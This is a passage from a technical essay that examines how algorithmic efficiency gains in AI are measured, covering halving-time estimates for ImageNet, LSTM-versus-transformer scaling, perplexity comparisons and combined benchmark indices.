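The halving times for the AlexNet series, from about 12 to 18 months, were all measured at a single target, a top-5 accuracy of 79.1%. Another target might have given a different rate, which Erdil and Besiroglu see as the main problem with the method. An old method can reach an easy target with somewhat more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter little. If the target is hard, the old method may need an enormous amount of compute or fail with any amount, and algorithms then seem to explain almost all of the progress.

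### The tenfold range in Erdil and Besiroglu's appendix

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that the measured rate could vary about tenfold depending on the target score. Their evidence is a table of halving times for five levels of top-1 accuracy. AlexNet's top-1 accuracy is about 63%.

| Target (top-1 accuracy) | Halving time in the appendix (months) | Annual factor | Halving time recalculated from the fitted model for 2017 (months) |
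|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9 | 7.66 |
| 70% | 7.46 | 3.0 | 7.44 |
| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5 | 6.69 |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7 | 5.36 |
| 88% | 0.67 | About 250,000 | Out of reach |

The first four halving times differ by a factor of only 1.4, so the tenfold range comes from the last row. Nobody observed a 250,000-fold saving in a year. Erdil and Besiroglu don't explain how they calculated the table, but the last column suggests that they used their statistical model of ImageNet results. The model reproduces the first four rows to within a tenth of a month if one fixes the training data at ImageNet's size and uses the 2017 rate of progress.

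In that model, accuracy is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. One rises with compute and the other with the amount of training data, and both rise over the years as methods improve. For a network that trains only on ImageNet, the data number sets a ceiling on accuracy. With the published parameters, the ceiling is 85.6% in 2012 and 86.7% in 2017, and it reaches 88% only in 2023. A network close to the ceiling needs a vast amount of compute, but a slight rise in the ceiling makes most of it unnecessary. The halving time of 0.67 months therefore probably reflects how the formula behaves near its limit.

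Even the milder trend in the other rows is uncertain. Under the model's assumptions, a year's progress on the compute side is equivalent to the same multiple of compute at every scale, so without the rising ceiling the halving time would be 8.1 months for every target within reach. The estimated rise is small, and its confidence interval includes zero.

The choice of target can explain very little of the difference between Erdil and Besiroglu's halving time of nine months and Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that theirs is shorter partly because AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, but their table gives halving times of less than eight months at both 60% and 70%.

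### AlexNet's level and ResNet-50's level

Hernandez and Brown worried that their result might depend on the score they chose, so they made what they call a shallow investigation of a harder target, ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy of 92.9%. They report that the compute needed to reach it halved every 17 months, compared with every 16 months for AlexNet's accuracy, and they were surprised that the rates were so close.

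The 17-month halving time comes from just two networks, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-b1. It also doesn't match the numbers printed beside it, since a tenfold saving in four years is a halving every 14.4 months. OpenAI's repository dates ResNet-50 to January 2015, although the paper appeared that December, and correcting EfficientNet-b1's compute for the missing factor of three reduces the saving to about 7.7-fold. Depending on which date is used and whether the compute is corrected, the two networks give a halving time of 12.5 to 18 months.

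A harder target has fewer data points because many efficient networks never reach it. None of the first five models to set records for the least compute needed to match AlexNet came near 92.9% in these experiments. GoogLeNet ended at 88.0%, and the MobileNets and ShuffleNets, designed for phones, were too small to reach the target.

Hernandez and Brown also compared the compute needed to run a finished network. It halved every 15 months at AlexNet's accuracy and every 13 months at ResNet-50's, with each estimate again based on one pair of networks. None of this suggests that the choice between these two levels has a large effect, and Erdil and Besiroglu's table gives no reason to expect one. ResNet-50 has a top-1 accuracy of about 76%, and the halving time in the table changes by only a month between 60% and 80%. Two networks per level are too few to detect a difference that small.

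### Two methods with different curves

The dependence on the target follows from how each method's performance improves with compute. Take the lowest loss that a method can reach with each amount of compute C, choosing the best model size each time. For many neural networks this loss falls roughly as a power of C. Suppose the old method's loss is a × C^(−p) and the new method's is b × C^(−q). The compute each method needs for a target loss L is

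C_old = (a/L)^(1/p) and C_new = (b/L)^(1/q),

so the efficiency factor is

R(L) = C_old / C_new = a^(1/p) × b^(−1/q) × L^(1/q − 1/p).

If p equals q, the exponent of L is zero, so R is (a/b)^(1/p) at every target loss, and the two methods give parallel lines on a graph with logarithmic axes. For example, if the old loss is 10 × C^(−0.05) and the new loss is 9 × C^(−0.05), the new method needs about 8.2 times less compute at any target. If q is larger than p, the new method's line is steeper, and R grows as the target loss gets lower.

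Now suppose the old method's loss is 10 × C^(−0.05) and the new method's is 20 × C^(−0.07). The last column assumes the methods appeared four years apart.

| Target loss | Old method (FLOP) | New method (FLOP) | Efficiency factor | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.0 × 10^16 | 1.2 × 10^16 | 2.6 | 35 |
| 1.2 | 2.6 × 10^18 | 2.9 × 10^17 | 9 | 15 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 × 10^20 | 3.9 × 10^18 | 26 | 10 |

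All three halving times are correct for the same pair of methods. The lines cross at a loss of about 1.77, which both methods reach with 1.1 × 10^15 FLOP. At a loss of 2.0, the new method needs twice as much compute as the old one, so it wouldn't set a record.

Ordinary algorithms behave the same way. A sorting program whose running time grows slowly with list length may have a large fixed overhead, which makes it slower than a cruder program on short lists. Erdil and Besiroglu give an example from image recognition. In 2022, Karpathy tested a miniature vision transformer, a much newer design, with the same compute as a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. The transformer performed poorly.

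Studies that report a single rate of progress usually assume that the lines relating capability to log(compute) at different times are parallel. Ho and colleagues, for instance, model a language model's capability as k × log(compute) + b, where the slope k stays fixed and b rises as methods improve. They acknowledge that if progress changes the slope instead, the compute saved differs between capability levels.

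### An LSTM against a transformer

The most direct evidence that the slopes differ comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from an earlier estimate that language-model training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and looked for innovations that could account for it. When they tested individual improvements to a small transformer, most saved little compute. For example, a newer activation function, SwiGLU, improved efficiency 1.17-fold, and a newer way of encoding word positions improved it 1.44-fold.

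They then compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and were the usual choice for language modelling before the transformer. They trained both designs at many sizes, with the transformers ranging from about 1.6 to 29 million parameters, on the same collection of web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design. From the lowest loss at each amount of compute, they subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the loss that even a perfect model would have on this text, and fitted a power law to the rest. In a 2026 revision of the paper, the fitted curves are

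LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093).

With L − 1.9 in place of L in the formula, R is proportional to (L − 1.9)^(−4.2). Lowering the target loss from 5.3 to 4.4 reduces L − 1.9 from 3.4 to 2.5, which should increase the transformer's advantage about 3.6-fold. Gundlach and colleagues report savings of 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 29-fold at 4.4. The first version of their paper, from November 2025, gave 6.3-fold and 26-fold. The transformer reaches these losses with roughly 10^15 and 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

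Later changes to the transformer hardly affected the slope. When Gundlach and colleagues undid four of them at once, including the new activation function and position encoding, the exponent moved only from 0.093 to 0.089. Together, the four changes reduced the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3 by a factor of 1.33. The reductions measured one at a time multiply to a factor of 3.55, so multiplying them greatly overstates the combined effect, as it did for the five ideas behind the ImageNet result.

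Even the 26-fold saving relies on extrapolation. To match a transformer trained with 3 × 10^16 FLOP, the LSTM would need 26 times as much compute, or about 8 × 10^17 FLOP. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs all used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate extends the LSTM's trend line by nearly a factor of ten in compute.

The LSTM's slope also depends on how well Gundlach and colleagues tuned it. They began with published settings that included dropout, and turning dropout off lowered the loss of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted LSTM curve, the same improvement would take about eight times as much compute, which matches the transformer's whole advantage at a loss of 5.3. They acknowledge that there is little research on how LSTMs scale and that better settings at each size could narrow the gap. The training signal also reached back only 32 tokens in the LSTM, compared with 128 in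 the transformer, which may have hurt the LSTM's results.

Other evidence on the slopes is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite two earlier studies. Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that transformers also have a steeper curve for speech, while Bansal and colleagues (2022) found little difference among several designs, including a mixture of LSTM and transformer. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) attributes the transformer's better exponent to its use of long contexts. If so, using texts of 128 tokens would understate its advantage. The paper also notes that improvements by a constant factor are more common than improvements in the exponent.

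### Extending the lines to 10^23 FLOP

A small difference in slope between two curves produces a very large gap over many orders of magnitude. In the first version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, their figure for the largest training runs of 2025, and estimated a total saving of 21,400-fold relative to the LSTM. They attribute a factor of 846 to the move from LSTMs to transformers and a factor of nearly 10 to better choices of model size. The later changes to the transformer and a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models make up the rest.

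Gundlach and colleagues state that the two largest contributions, both of which depend on scale, account for 91% of the gains. This percentage is a share of the logarithm of the gains, equal to about 13 of the 14.4 doublings. For 2012 to 2023, they first calculated a total gain of 6,930-fold, which the revision lowers to 3,360-fold. The share that depends on scale remains nearly nine-tenths.

The gain from choosing model size better first falls and then rises as compute increases. A widely used rule from 2020 was to spend extra compute mostly on larger models, but Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended increasing parameters and data about equally. Gundlach and colleagues assume that Hoffmann's loss formula is correct. By their equation, the newer rule cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2.6 at 10^16 FLOP, only 7% at 10^18, a factor of 3.4 at 10^22 and a factor of 7.3 at 10^23. Where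 the gain is falling, a harder target makes the improvement look smaller.

Epoch AI objects that the experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, so the result at 10^23 FLOP extrapolates over five orders of magnitude. If a transformer trained with 10^23 FLOP is 20,000 times as efficient as an LSTM, the LSTM would need 2 × 10^27 FLOP to match it, about ten orders of magnitude more than the largest LSTM run. Nobody knows whether an LSTM's loss would keep falling on the same trend that far.

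In the revised paper, Gundlach and colleagues test how much the slopes matter by keeping the losses at 10^16 FLOP as measured and changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. The saving for 2012 to 2023 then ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, compared with 3,360-fold without the change. These limits correspond to halving times of about 15 and 9 months. The statistical error in each fitted exponent is much smaller than this, but it doesn't cover poor tuning or a curve that bends outside the measured range. The experiments are fairly convincing evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but the size of that advantage in the largest training runs is very uncertain.

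Steeper curves can also create apparent progress when methods don't change. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that all use the same methods but have a growing compute budget. Their efficiency appears to improve by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

Holding the target fixed avoids this illusion, since a larger budget doesn't change how much compute a given method needs for a given score. But the resulting rate may hold only near that score, which seriously limits its use for forecasting much larger models. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, shows how much scale matters. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 is 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, and efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead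 of 7. Almost all of the 155-fold gain still comes from replacing the LSTM with the transformer.

The part that depends on scale could be larger still. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture-of-experts models save a constant factor of two, but Forethought cites one study that estimates a sevenfold saving at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates a 20-fold saving at 10^20. The estimates differ widely, but in both studies the saving grows with compute. Forethought also mentions a study in which the effect runs the other way. Filtering the training data helped at small scales but eventually did harm as compute increased, so this technique would look best when measured at a score that is easy to reach.

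*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers developed methods that favour large scales because training budgets were growing. With a fixed budget, they might have found more ways to improve small training runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. If so, the observed slopes partly reflect what researchers were trying to achieve.

### Targets that no earlier system reached

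The efficiency factor leaves out whatever made the first success possible. Hernandez and Brown note that this applies to AlexNet. No earlier system had matched its accuracy, and they did not try to estimate how much compute older methods would have needed to reach it. They believe that AlexNet was a large advance in efficiency and that the factor of 44 may therefore strongly underestimate progress in image classification.

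In another example, from Go, they suggest that DQN, the game-playing network from 2013, could easily have needed at least 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo to reach AlphaGo's level. They also argue that new capabilities might represent efficiency gains of 100-fold or more. These are informed guesses, since nobody has trained the older systems at such a scale.

This omission can reverse the effect that Erdil and Besiroglu describe. Suppose that, in the invented example above, nobody ever spends more than 10^19 FLOP on the old method, so its loss never falls below about 1.12. At a target of 1.2, a researcher has results for both methods and finds a ninefold saving. At a target of 1.0, the series begins with the new method, at 3.9 × 10^18 FLOP, so the 26-fold saving doesn't appear in it. Measured progress is therefore smaller at the harder target, even though the new method's advantage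 is greater there.

The same thing probably affects the comparison between AlexNet's level and ResNet-50's. ResNet-50 already used batch normalisation and residual connections, so only the series that starts with AlexNet can include the compute saved by those ideas. The two halving times might therefore have been similar even if the ideas saved much more compute at the harder target.

Hernandez and Brown suggest extending the older method's curve to estimate the missing compute. Gundlach and colleagues did this for the LSTM, but such an extension is uncertain. It also fails if the older method's performance levels off before reaching the target, because no amount of compute would then be enough. Gundlach and colleagues treat the efficiency gain as undefined in that case.

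Even a finite answer may mean little, because if the comparison goes back far enough, the older method is brute-force search and the calculated reduction in compute is enormous. For such cases, Hernandez and Brown recommend examining the whole curve of performance against compute instead of a single efficiency factor.

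## Language models measured by translation score and perplexity

Hernandez and Brown first extended their measurement from images to language through machine translation. They used WMT'14, a standard English-to-French test scored by BLEU. BLEU ranges from 0 to 100 and reflects how many of the words and short phrases in a machine's translation also appear in a human one. They took as targets the scores of two older systems, Seq2Seq from 2014 and GNMT, Google's neural translation system, from 2016. For both targets, the later model was the 2017 Transformer, which came in base and big sizes.

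Each calculation divides the older system's compute by the part of the Transformer's training that was needed to match its score. The base model matched Seq2Seq about 20% of the way through its run, and the big model matched GNMT at about 68%:

Seq2Seq: 4.0 × 10^19 / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10^18) ≈ 61

GNMT: 1.4 × 10^20 / (0.68 × 2.3 × 10^19) ≈ 9.

Hernandez and Brown give the periods as three years and one year, which means the compute needed halved about every 6 months over the first period and every 4 months over the second. The compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy halved every 16 months.

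Each comparison has only two systems, so there is no third point to help detect a bad figure. A factor-of-two error in one compute estimate would change the first halving time to 5.2 or 7.3 months and the second to 2.9 or 5.5 months. Larger errors are possible. Counting only one of Seq2Seq's five networks would reduce the saving to about 12-fold, though the score to match would also be lower. For GNMT, the base model reached Seq2Seq's level at 68% according to the written explanation, but this is apparently a slip, since the calculation uses the big model's compute. With the base model's compute, the saving would be 62-fold instead of 9-fold.

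The two comparisons aren't independent either, because both end with the Transformer. A trend that ends at a breakthrough looks steeper than one that includes the years of slower progress after it.

### Why perplexities are hard to compare

BLEU only works for systems that translate. For language models in general, researchers have long used perplexity. The model reads a test text and, before each token, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss L is the average of −ln(probability of the token that actually came next), and perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

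Every network in the ImageNet study used the same training images, labels and test set. Language models usually differ in all three, so a fixed perplexity is a less stable target than a fixed accuracy.

The most basic problem in comparing perplexities is that models can have different vocabularies, and perplexity is averaged over tokens. If one model has a perplexity of 100 per word on a 1,000-word text, another that splits the text into 1,300 shorter tokens and predicts the whole text equally well has a perplexity of 100^(1000/1300), or about 35, per token. Converting both results to the same unit removes this effect, but a model with a small vocabulary can also replace rare words with a single "unknown" symbol, which is easier to predict than the words themselves.

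The amount of preceding text also affects loss, because more context makes the next token easier to guess. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the yearly reduction in loss from growing context lengths was roughly 10–60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress. Part of this is real progress, since better methods made long contexts practical, but part may come from testing newer models with more context.

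The study, which came before Ho's work on capability bands, also collected examples of how much other details change perplexity. By its main estimate, a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so each effect can be expressed in years of progress:

| Change | Effect on perplexity | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting words into smaller pieces, in one LSTM | About 30% lower | 3.4 years |
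| Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a training set of fixed size | From 8.27 to 5.59 | 3.7 years |
| Undoing the unusual formatting of one test text | About 10% lower | 1 year |
| Moving the context window through the test text in larger steps | Up to about 10% higher | 1 year, in the other direction |

Ho and colleagues argue that testing habits can't have changed enough from year to year to produce a steady 10% fall. That seems right for a trend over a decade, but the argument helps little when comparing two particular models, because one difference in testing procedure can change the result as much as years of progress would.

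Training text similar to the test can lower a model's perplexity, which can be mistaken for an improvement in method. Two of the most common tests, WikiText-2 and WikiText-103, consist of Wikipedia articles, so training on Wikipedia gives a model very similar text to learn from. The training data may even include the test articles, unless the developers removed them. Such contamination lowers perplexity without making the model better at predicting new text.

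Many papers don't report perplexity on the same text, or they leave out the model's size or the amount of training data. Requiring identical vocabulary, context and training text would leave very few models to compare.

### The estimate for 2012 to 2023

Ho and colleagues gathered about 410 models from 226 papers, including 25 models that they tested themselves. About 231 of the models had all the information they needed. The models date from 2012 to 2023, and their perplexities were measured on WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and the older Penn Treebank. They found that the compute needed to reach a given perplexity halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months.

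"Algorithmic progress in language models" fitted a formula to all of its models instead of tracing only the records, because few later models with known compute matched any particular earlier one, and the result depended on which earlier model was the target. In the paper's first version, from March 2024, direct comparisons found that the compute needed halved every 14.9 months at the level of Megatron-LM, 5.9 months at the level of GPT-2 and 6.9 months at the level of Gopher. The matches were also approximate. Models counted as matching Megatron-LM if their loss was between 2.87 and 3.06, which is a perplexity of 17.6 to 21.3. If perplexity improves by 10% a year, that range covers almost two years of progress.

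The formula extends the one that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their training runs. It treats each parameter and each token of training data as worth more every year:

loss = A / (N × e^(gY))^α + B / (D × e^(hY))^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D the amount of data and Y the number of years since a reference date. The rates g and h describe how fast methods improve the use of parameters and data. Because compute is roughly proportional to N × D, the halving time in years is ln 2 / (g + h).

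The fit gives g and h indirectly, as a yearly improvement divided by an exponent. For data, the improvement is 0.036 and the exponent β is 0.040, so h is 0.90. For parameters, the corresponding numbers are 0.004 and 0.068, so g is about 0.06. The sum is 0.96, which gives a halving time of 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on 100 random resamples of the data and report the median, 8.4 months. The data can't reliably separate the two kinds of progress, because a fit with a higher g tends to have a lower h, but the sum is more stable.

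This quantity differs slightly from the fall in training compute because D is the size of the dataset, ignoring repeated passes, whereas training compute depends on every token the model processes. When Ho and colleagues included repeats, they found a halving time of 3.5 months if they dropped the roughly 90 models with an unknown number of passes, and 9.1 months if they assumed one pass for each. They consider the results broadly consistent because the confidence intervals overlap, but the two figures correspond to annual factors of about 11 and 2.5.

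The formula also assumes that better methods save the same share of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues tried versions in which the exponents change over time and saw little sign of change, unlike Gundlach and colleagues in their later LSTM experiments. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total saving of about 22,000-fold, but Ho and colleagues did not observe even a 10,000-fold saving anywhere in the data. When they left out the transformers, the estimate became too noisy to show any progress or rule it out.

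### The revised interval

Later in 2024, Ho and colleagues published a revised version at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The estimated halving time stayed at about 8 months, but its interval widened to between 2 and 22 months, which means the compute needed falls by a factor of between 1.5 and 64 each year. Parker Whitfill of MIT found an error in the study's code. According to Epoch AI, the error made little difference, and the interval widened because of updated data.

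The two versions suggest another reason for most of the widening:

| Halving time in months | March 2024 | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred formula | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3) |
| Several formulas combined | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 (1.7 to 22.5) |
| Direct comparison, Megatron-LM's level | 14.9 | 11.7 |
| Other direct comparisons | 5.9 and 6.9 | 16.6 |

The first headline interval came from the preferred formula alone, while the second came from combining many formulas. The combined estimate already had a very wide interval in March. The preferred formula's interval is about as wide, in relative terms, as it was before, although the revision reports it at the 90% level instead of 95%. The main change is therefore that the headline interval now includes uncertainty about which formula is right. This is an improvement, since several formulas predicted unseen models about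 equally well.

The upper limit of 64 is sensitive to rounding, since the unrounded 1.7 months corresponds to a factor of about 130 a year. Ho and colleagues say there is reason to be sceptical of such fast rates. They label the interval as 90% in the abstract but 95% in the main results. A summary on Epoch AI's website, with the same title as the paper, still gives the older range of 5 to 14 months.

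The revised direct comparisons give halving times of 11.7 and 16.6 months, or annual factors of about 2.0 and 1.7. Both imply slower progress than the fitted estimate, but they are well within its interval. The accompanying text mentions savings of 5- to 100-fold "per year", which can't be right given those halving times and probably refers to the total savings.

### Whitfill's objection

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes all models from the same date were built with equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this can bias the estimated rate in either direction, because laboratories choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their methods are.

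If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, their models have low loss for both reasons. The formula doesn't account for the better methods, so β, which should measure only the effect of data, also includes the effect of methods and is too high. The rate of progress h is the yearly improvement divided by β, so the estimate of h is too low.

Alternatively, a laboratory with better methods might need less data to stay ahead and so spend less on it. Models trained on little data would then do surprisingly well, making the estimate of β too low and the estimated rate of progress too high. Whitfill finds both patterns plausible and doesn't claim to know which is more common.

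To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill ran simulations with the study's dates and dataset sizes, setting the true rate of progress in the use of data to a halving time of about 18 months. The fitted halving time was about 50 months when the correlation between data and the hidden quality of methods was 0.5, and about 9 months when it was −0.5. These numbers depend on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

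The note also includes a rough estimate for the real data. Experiments that hold methods fixed, including those of Hoffmann and colleagues, give a β of around 0.37, about nine times the 0.04 in the fitted formula. If selection bias caused the whole gap, the growth rate would be too high by a factor of about nine. Dividing the rate by nine would lengthen an 8-month halving time to 6 years and lower an annual factor of 2.8 to about 1.12.

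Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate and notes that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Much of the gap probably comes from how the two formulas treat the loss that no model can avoid. The experimental exponent describes only the loss that more data can remove. The fitted formula has no separate term for unavoidable loss, so its exponent has to be smaller to describe the same curve. For example, under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, doubling the data for a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens lowers its total loss by about 3.7%. A single-term formula with no unavoidable loss would need an exponent of only about 0.05 to produce the same fall, which is close to the fitted value of 0.04.

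Ho and colleagues doubt that the missing term matters, because adding one barely changed their exponents. But the fitted value of the added term was about zero for WikiText-103, so the test could hardly have shown a difference. Ho and colleagues think it more likely that their models cover too narrow a range of compute to estimate the exponent precisely. In either case, the ninefold figure is weak evidence about the size of the selection bias, which could still be large. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho accepts the argument and calls it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

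Whitfill extends the warning to almost any estimate based on published models instead of experiments. Tracing the lowest compute at a fixed score should be less prone to this bias, because it doesn't require an estimate of how loss depends on compute or data. That advantage shrinks when the target is a wide band of scores, because models at different points in the band aren't strictly comparable.

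The most direct remedy is to measure the effect of scale among models that share the same methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) did this in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* for the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which each include several sizes. They measured ability by the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, rather than by perplexity. They estimated that algorithms improve by a factor of about 3.5 a year, which they consider consistent with Ho and colleagues' result. This agreement makes an annual factor as low as 1.12 less likely, although the new estimate rests on only two model families and the two studies measure ability differently.

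## Language models measured by combined benchmark indices

Perplexity measures only how well a model predicts text. People who ask how much compute it takes to match GPT-4 usually mean matching its ability to answer questions, solve problems and write programs, which comes partly from post-training. Benchmarks with right and wrong answers measure that ability more directly, but few stay useful for long.

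### Why single tests wear out

A benchmark can distinguish two models only if they score differently on it. In their 2025 study, Ho and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was a much better model. Scores near 0% or 100% also give less precise estimates of capability. If scores follow an S-shaped curve as capability rises, an error of one percentage point in the score changes the estimated capability 13 times as much at 98% as at 50%.

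Developers stop running tests that the best models have mastered, even though researchers could still use those tests to find which new model reaches 50% with the least compute. Hardly anyone runs new tests on old models, either. GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, came out in November 2023. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, dropped it from its main index in September because the leading models had saturated it, meaning they scored too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. Measuring a trend across record models requires several of them with scores on the same scale, so researchers have turned to indices that combine many tests.

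### An average and a fitted scale

The simplest index is an average. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes one such index, which combines the results of tests that the company runs on every model with the same prompts. Version 3.0, in use from September to December 2025, gave equal weight to ten tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and other skills.

An average is easy to understand, but it counts a point on every test equally. Two of the ten tests measured work as an agent, in which the model operates a computer or handles a customer's request over many steps. If a developer starts training a model for such work and its score rises by 40 points on each of the two tests, the index rises by 8 points, even if the model improves at nothing else.

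Ho and colleagues instead estimate the difficulty of each test along with the capability of each model:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope describes how quickly the expected score rises around that point.

This lets a researcher compare models that were never given the same test. Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 2, and one model scores 82% on the easy test and 18% on the hard one. Its capability is 0.75 units above the easy test's difficulty and 0.75 below the hard test's, so the tests are 1.5 units apart. An old model that scored 50% on the easy test and a new one that scored 50% on the hard test must also be 1.5 units apart. In practice the slopes are unknown too, so the researcher estimates the slopes, difficulties and capabilities together.

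Ho and colleagues used 1,324 benchmark scores to place 179 models and 38 tests on a common scale. The scores cover less than a fifth of the possible pairs of model and test. They set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year.

Epoch AI publishes a version of this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. A model needs about 35 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope. Either gain would raise an average of raw scores by the same amount. The current version of the index also gives a range of plausible values for each model. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*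 (Barry, 2026) presents this as a better-justified account of the uncertainty.

Both indices reduce a model's performance to one number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a software test than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a test that involves images. Two models with the same index value have therefore reached the same target only on average, and their scores on individual tests can differ.

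### Twelve lines on the Artificial Analysis index

Aaron Scher of MIRI applied the "lines on a graph" approach to version 3.0 of the Artificial Analysis index in December 2025. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher set a threshold at every fifth point from 5 to 65, found the record models for each, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute. He took the compute figures from Epoch AI's database, using only those graded Confident or Likely. The threshold at 65 had only one record model, so only the other twelve have a line.

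Scher tested the lines by removing the records one at a time, picking the records again each time and refitting the lines. The last column gives the lowest and highest results.

| Threshold | Models at or above it | Record models | Period | Annual factor | Annual factor with one record removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | Mar 2023 – Aug 2025 | 16 | 9 to 22 |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | Mar 2023 – Apr 2024 | 70 | 1.2 to 10 million |
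| 15 | 57 | 6 | Mar 2023 – July 2025 | 11 | 8 to 13 |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | Mar 2023 – July 2025 | 9 | 8 to 33 |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 210 | 50 to 320 |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | Dec 2024 – Sept 2025 | 17 | 14 to 26 |
| 35 | 30 | 5 | Jan – Sept 2025 | 26 | 21 to 9,500 |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | Jan – Sept 2025 | 17 | 8.5 to 17,000 |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | Feb – Sept 2025 | 30,000 | 3,300 to 210,000 |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | Aug – Sept 2025 | 2.1 | Too few records |
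| 55 | 6 | 2 | Aug – Sept 2025 | 11 | Too few records |
| 60 | 3 | 2 | Aug – Sept 2025 | 5.7 | Too few records |

Scher summarised these results in two ways. A weighted mean of the slopes on a logarithmic scale gives an annual factor of 57 (rounded to 60 in the title) and a halving time of about 2 months. Scher chose the weights by judgement and gave zero weight to scores of 50 or above. The median of all twelve slopes gives an annual factor of 16 and a halving time of about 3 months.

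Most of the gap between the weighted mean of 57 and the median of 16 comes from the threshold at 45. Excluding that threshold lowers the weighted mean to about 25, and also excluding the threshold at 25 lowers it to 17. The median therefore better summarizes what happened at most thresholds.

The series at 45 is the one in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the score with less compute than Grok 3 had used a week earlier. The fitted line falls about 330-fold in less than seven months, and extending that slope to a full year gives the factor of 30,000. Without Grok 3 the factor is still about 3,300, so Grok 3's high compute use doesn't explain the whole result. But less than seven months of data is weak evidence for a yearly rate.

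The last column also shows that removing a record can make a line much steeper. The series at 35 and 40 start on 20 January 2025, four weeks before Grok 3 came out. Without their first model, they probably start with Grok 3, which would explain why their factors rise into the thousands. Scher concluded that outliers were not the main reason for the high rates, since most of the lowest results are still high. That seems right for rates around 10, but the check gives little support to the figure of 57.

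The twelve lines are also far from independent, because a model that scores 45 counts towards every lower threshold too. Three series end on 15 July 2025 and five on 10 September 2025, so the series in each group probably end with the same efficient model. An error in the compute figure for either model would change the slopes of several lines.

Early versions of the analysis gave much higher rates, such as 200-fold a year, because a few entries in the compute database were wrong, including those for Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B. Scher found the mistakes by checking the models that most affected the lines, and corrected some estimates by hand. Some overestimates of compute may well remain, because they usually go unnoticed, whereas an underestimate is likely to set a record and attract attention.

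The choice of data affects the weighted mean much less than the median. When Scher included every estimate, however uncertain, instead of only the Confident ones, the weighted mean rose from 47 to 55 and the median from 13 to 70. Grok 4 also became the first model in the series at the threshold of 50, and the annual factor there rose to 2.7 × 10^16. That factor doesn't affect the weighted mean, but it adds another high value to those used for the median.

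The data contain too few weak models. GPT-4, which scored 21.5, is the first model in the series for target scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20, although weaker models had almost certainly reached the lowest of these targets earlier. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, scored 8.3, but the database has no compute figure for it. Starting the series for a score of 5 with a model as large as GPT-4 probably makes the line too steep.

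Artificial Analysis had only estimated some of the older models' scores, without explaining how. Yafah Edelman, a researcher at Epoch AI, objected that this left the basis for the early part of the lines unknown. Scher replied that the results were similar with only models from July 2024 onwards, most of which had measured scores. For those models, the median was about 17 and the weighted mean about 71.

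### Capability bands and three Llama families

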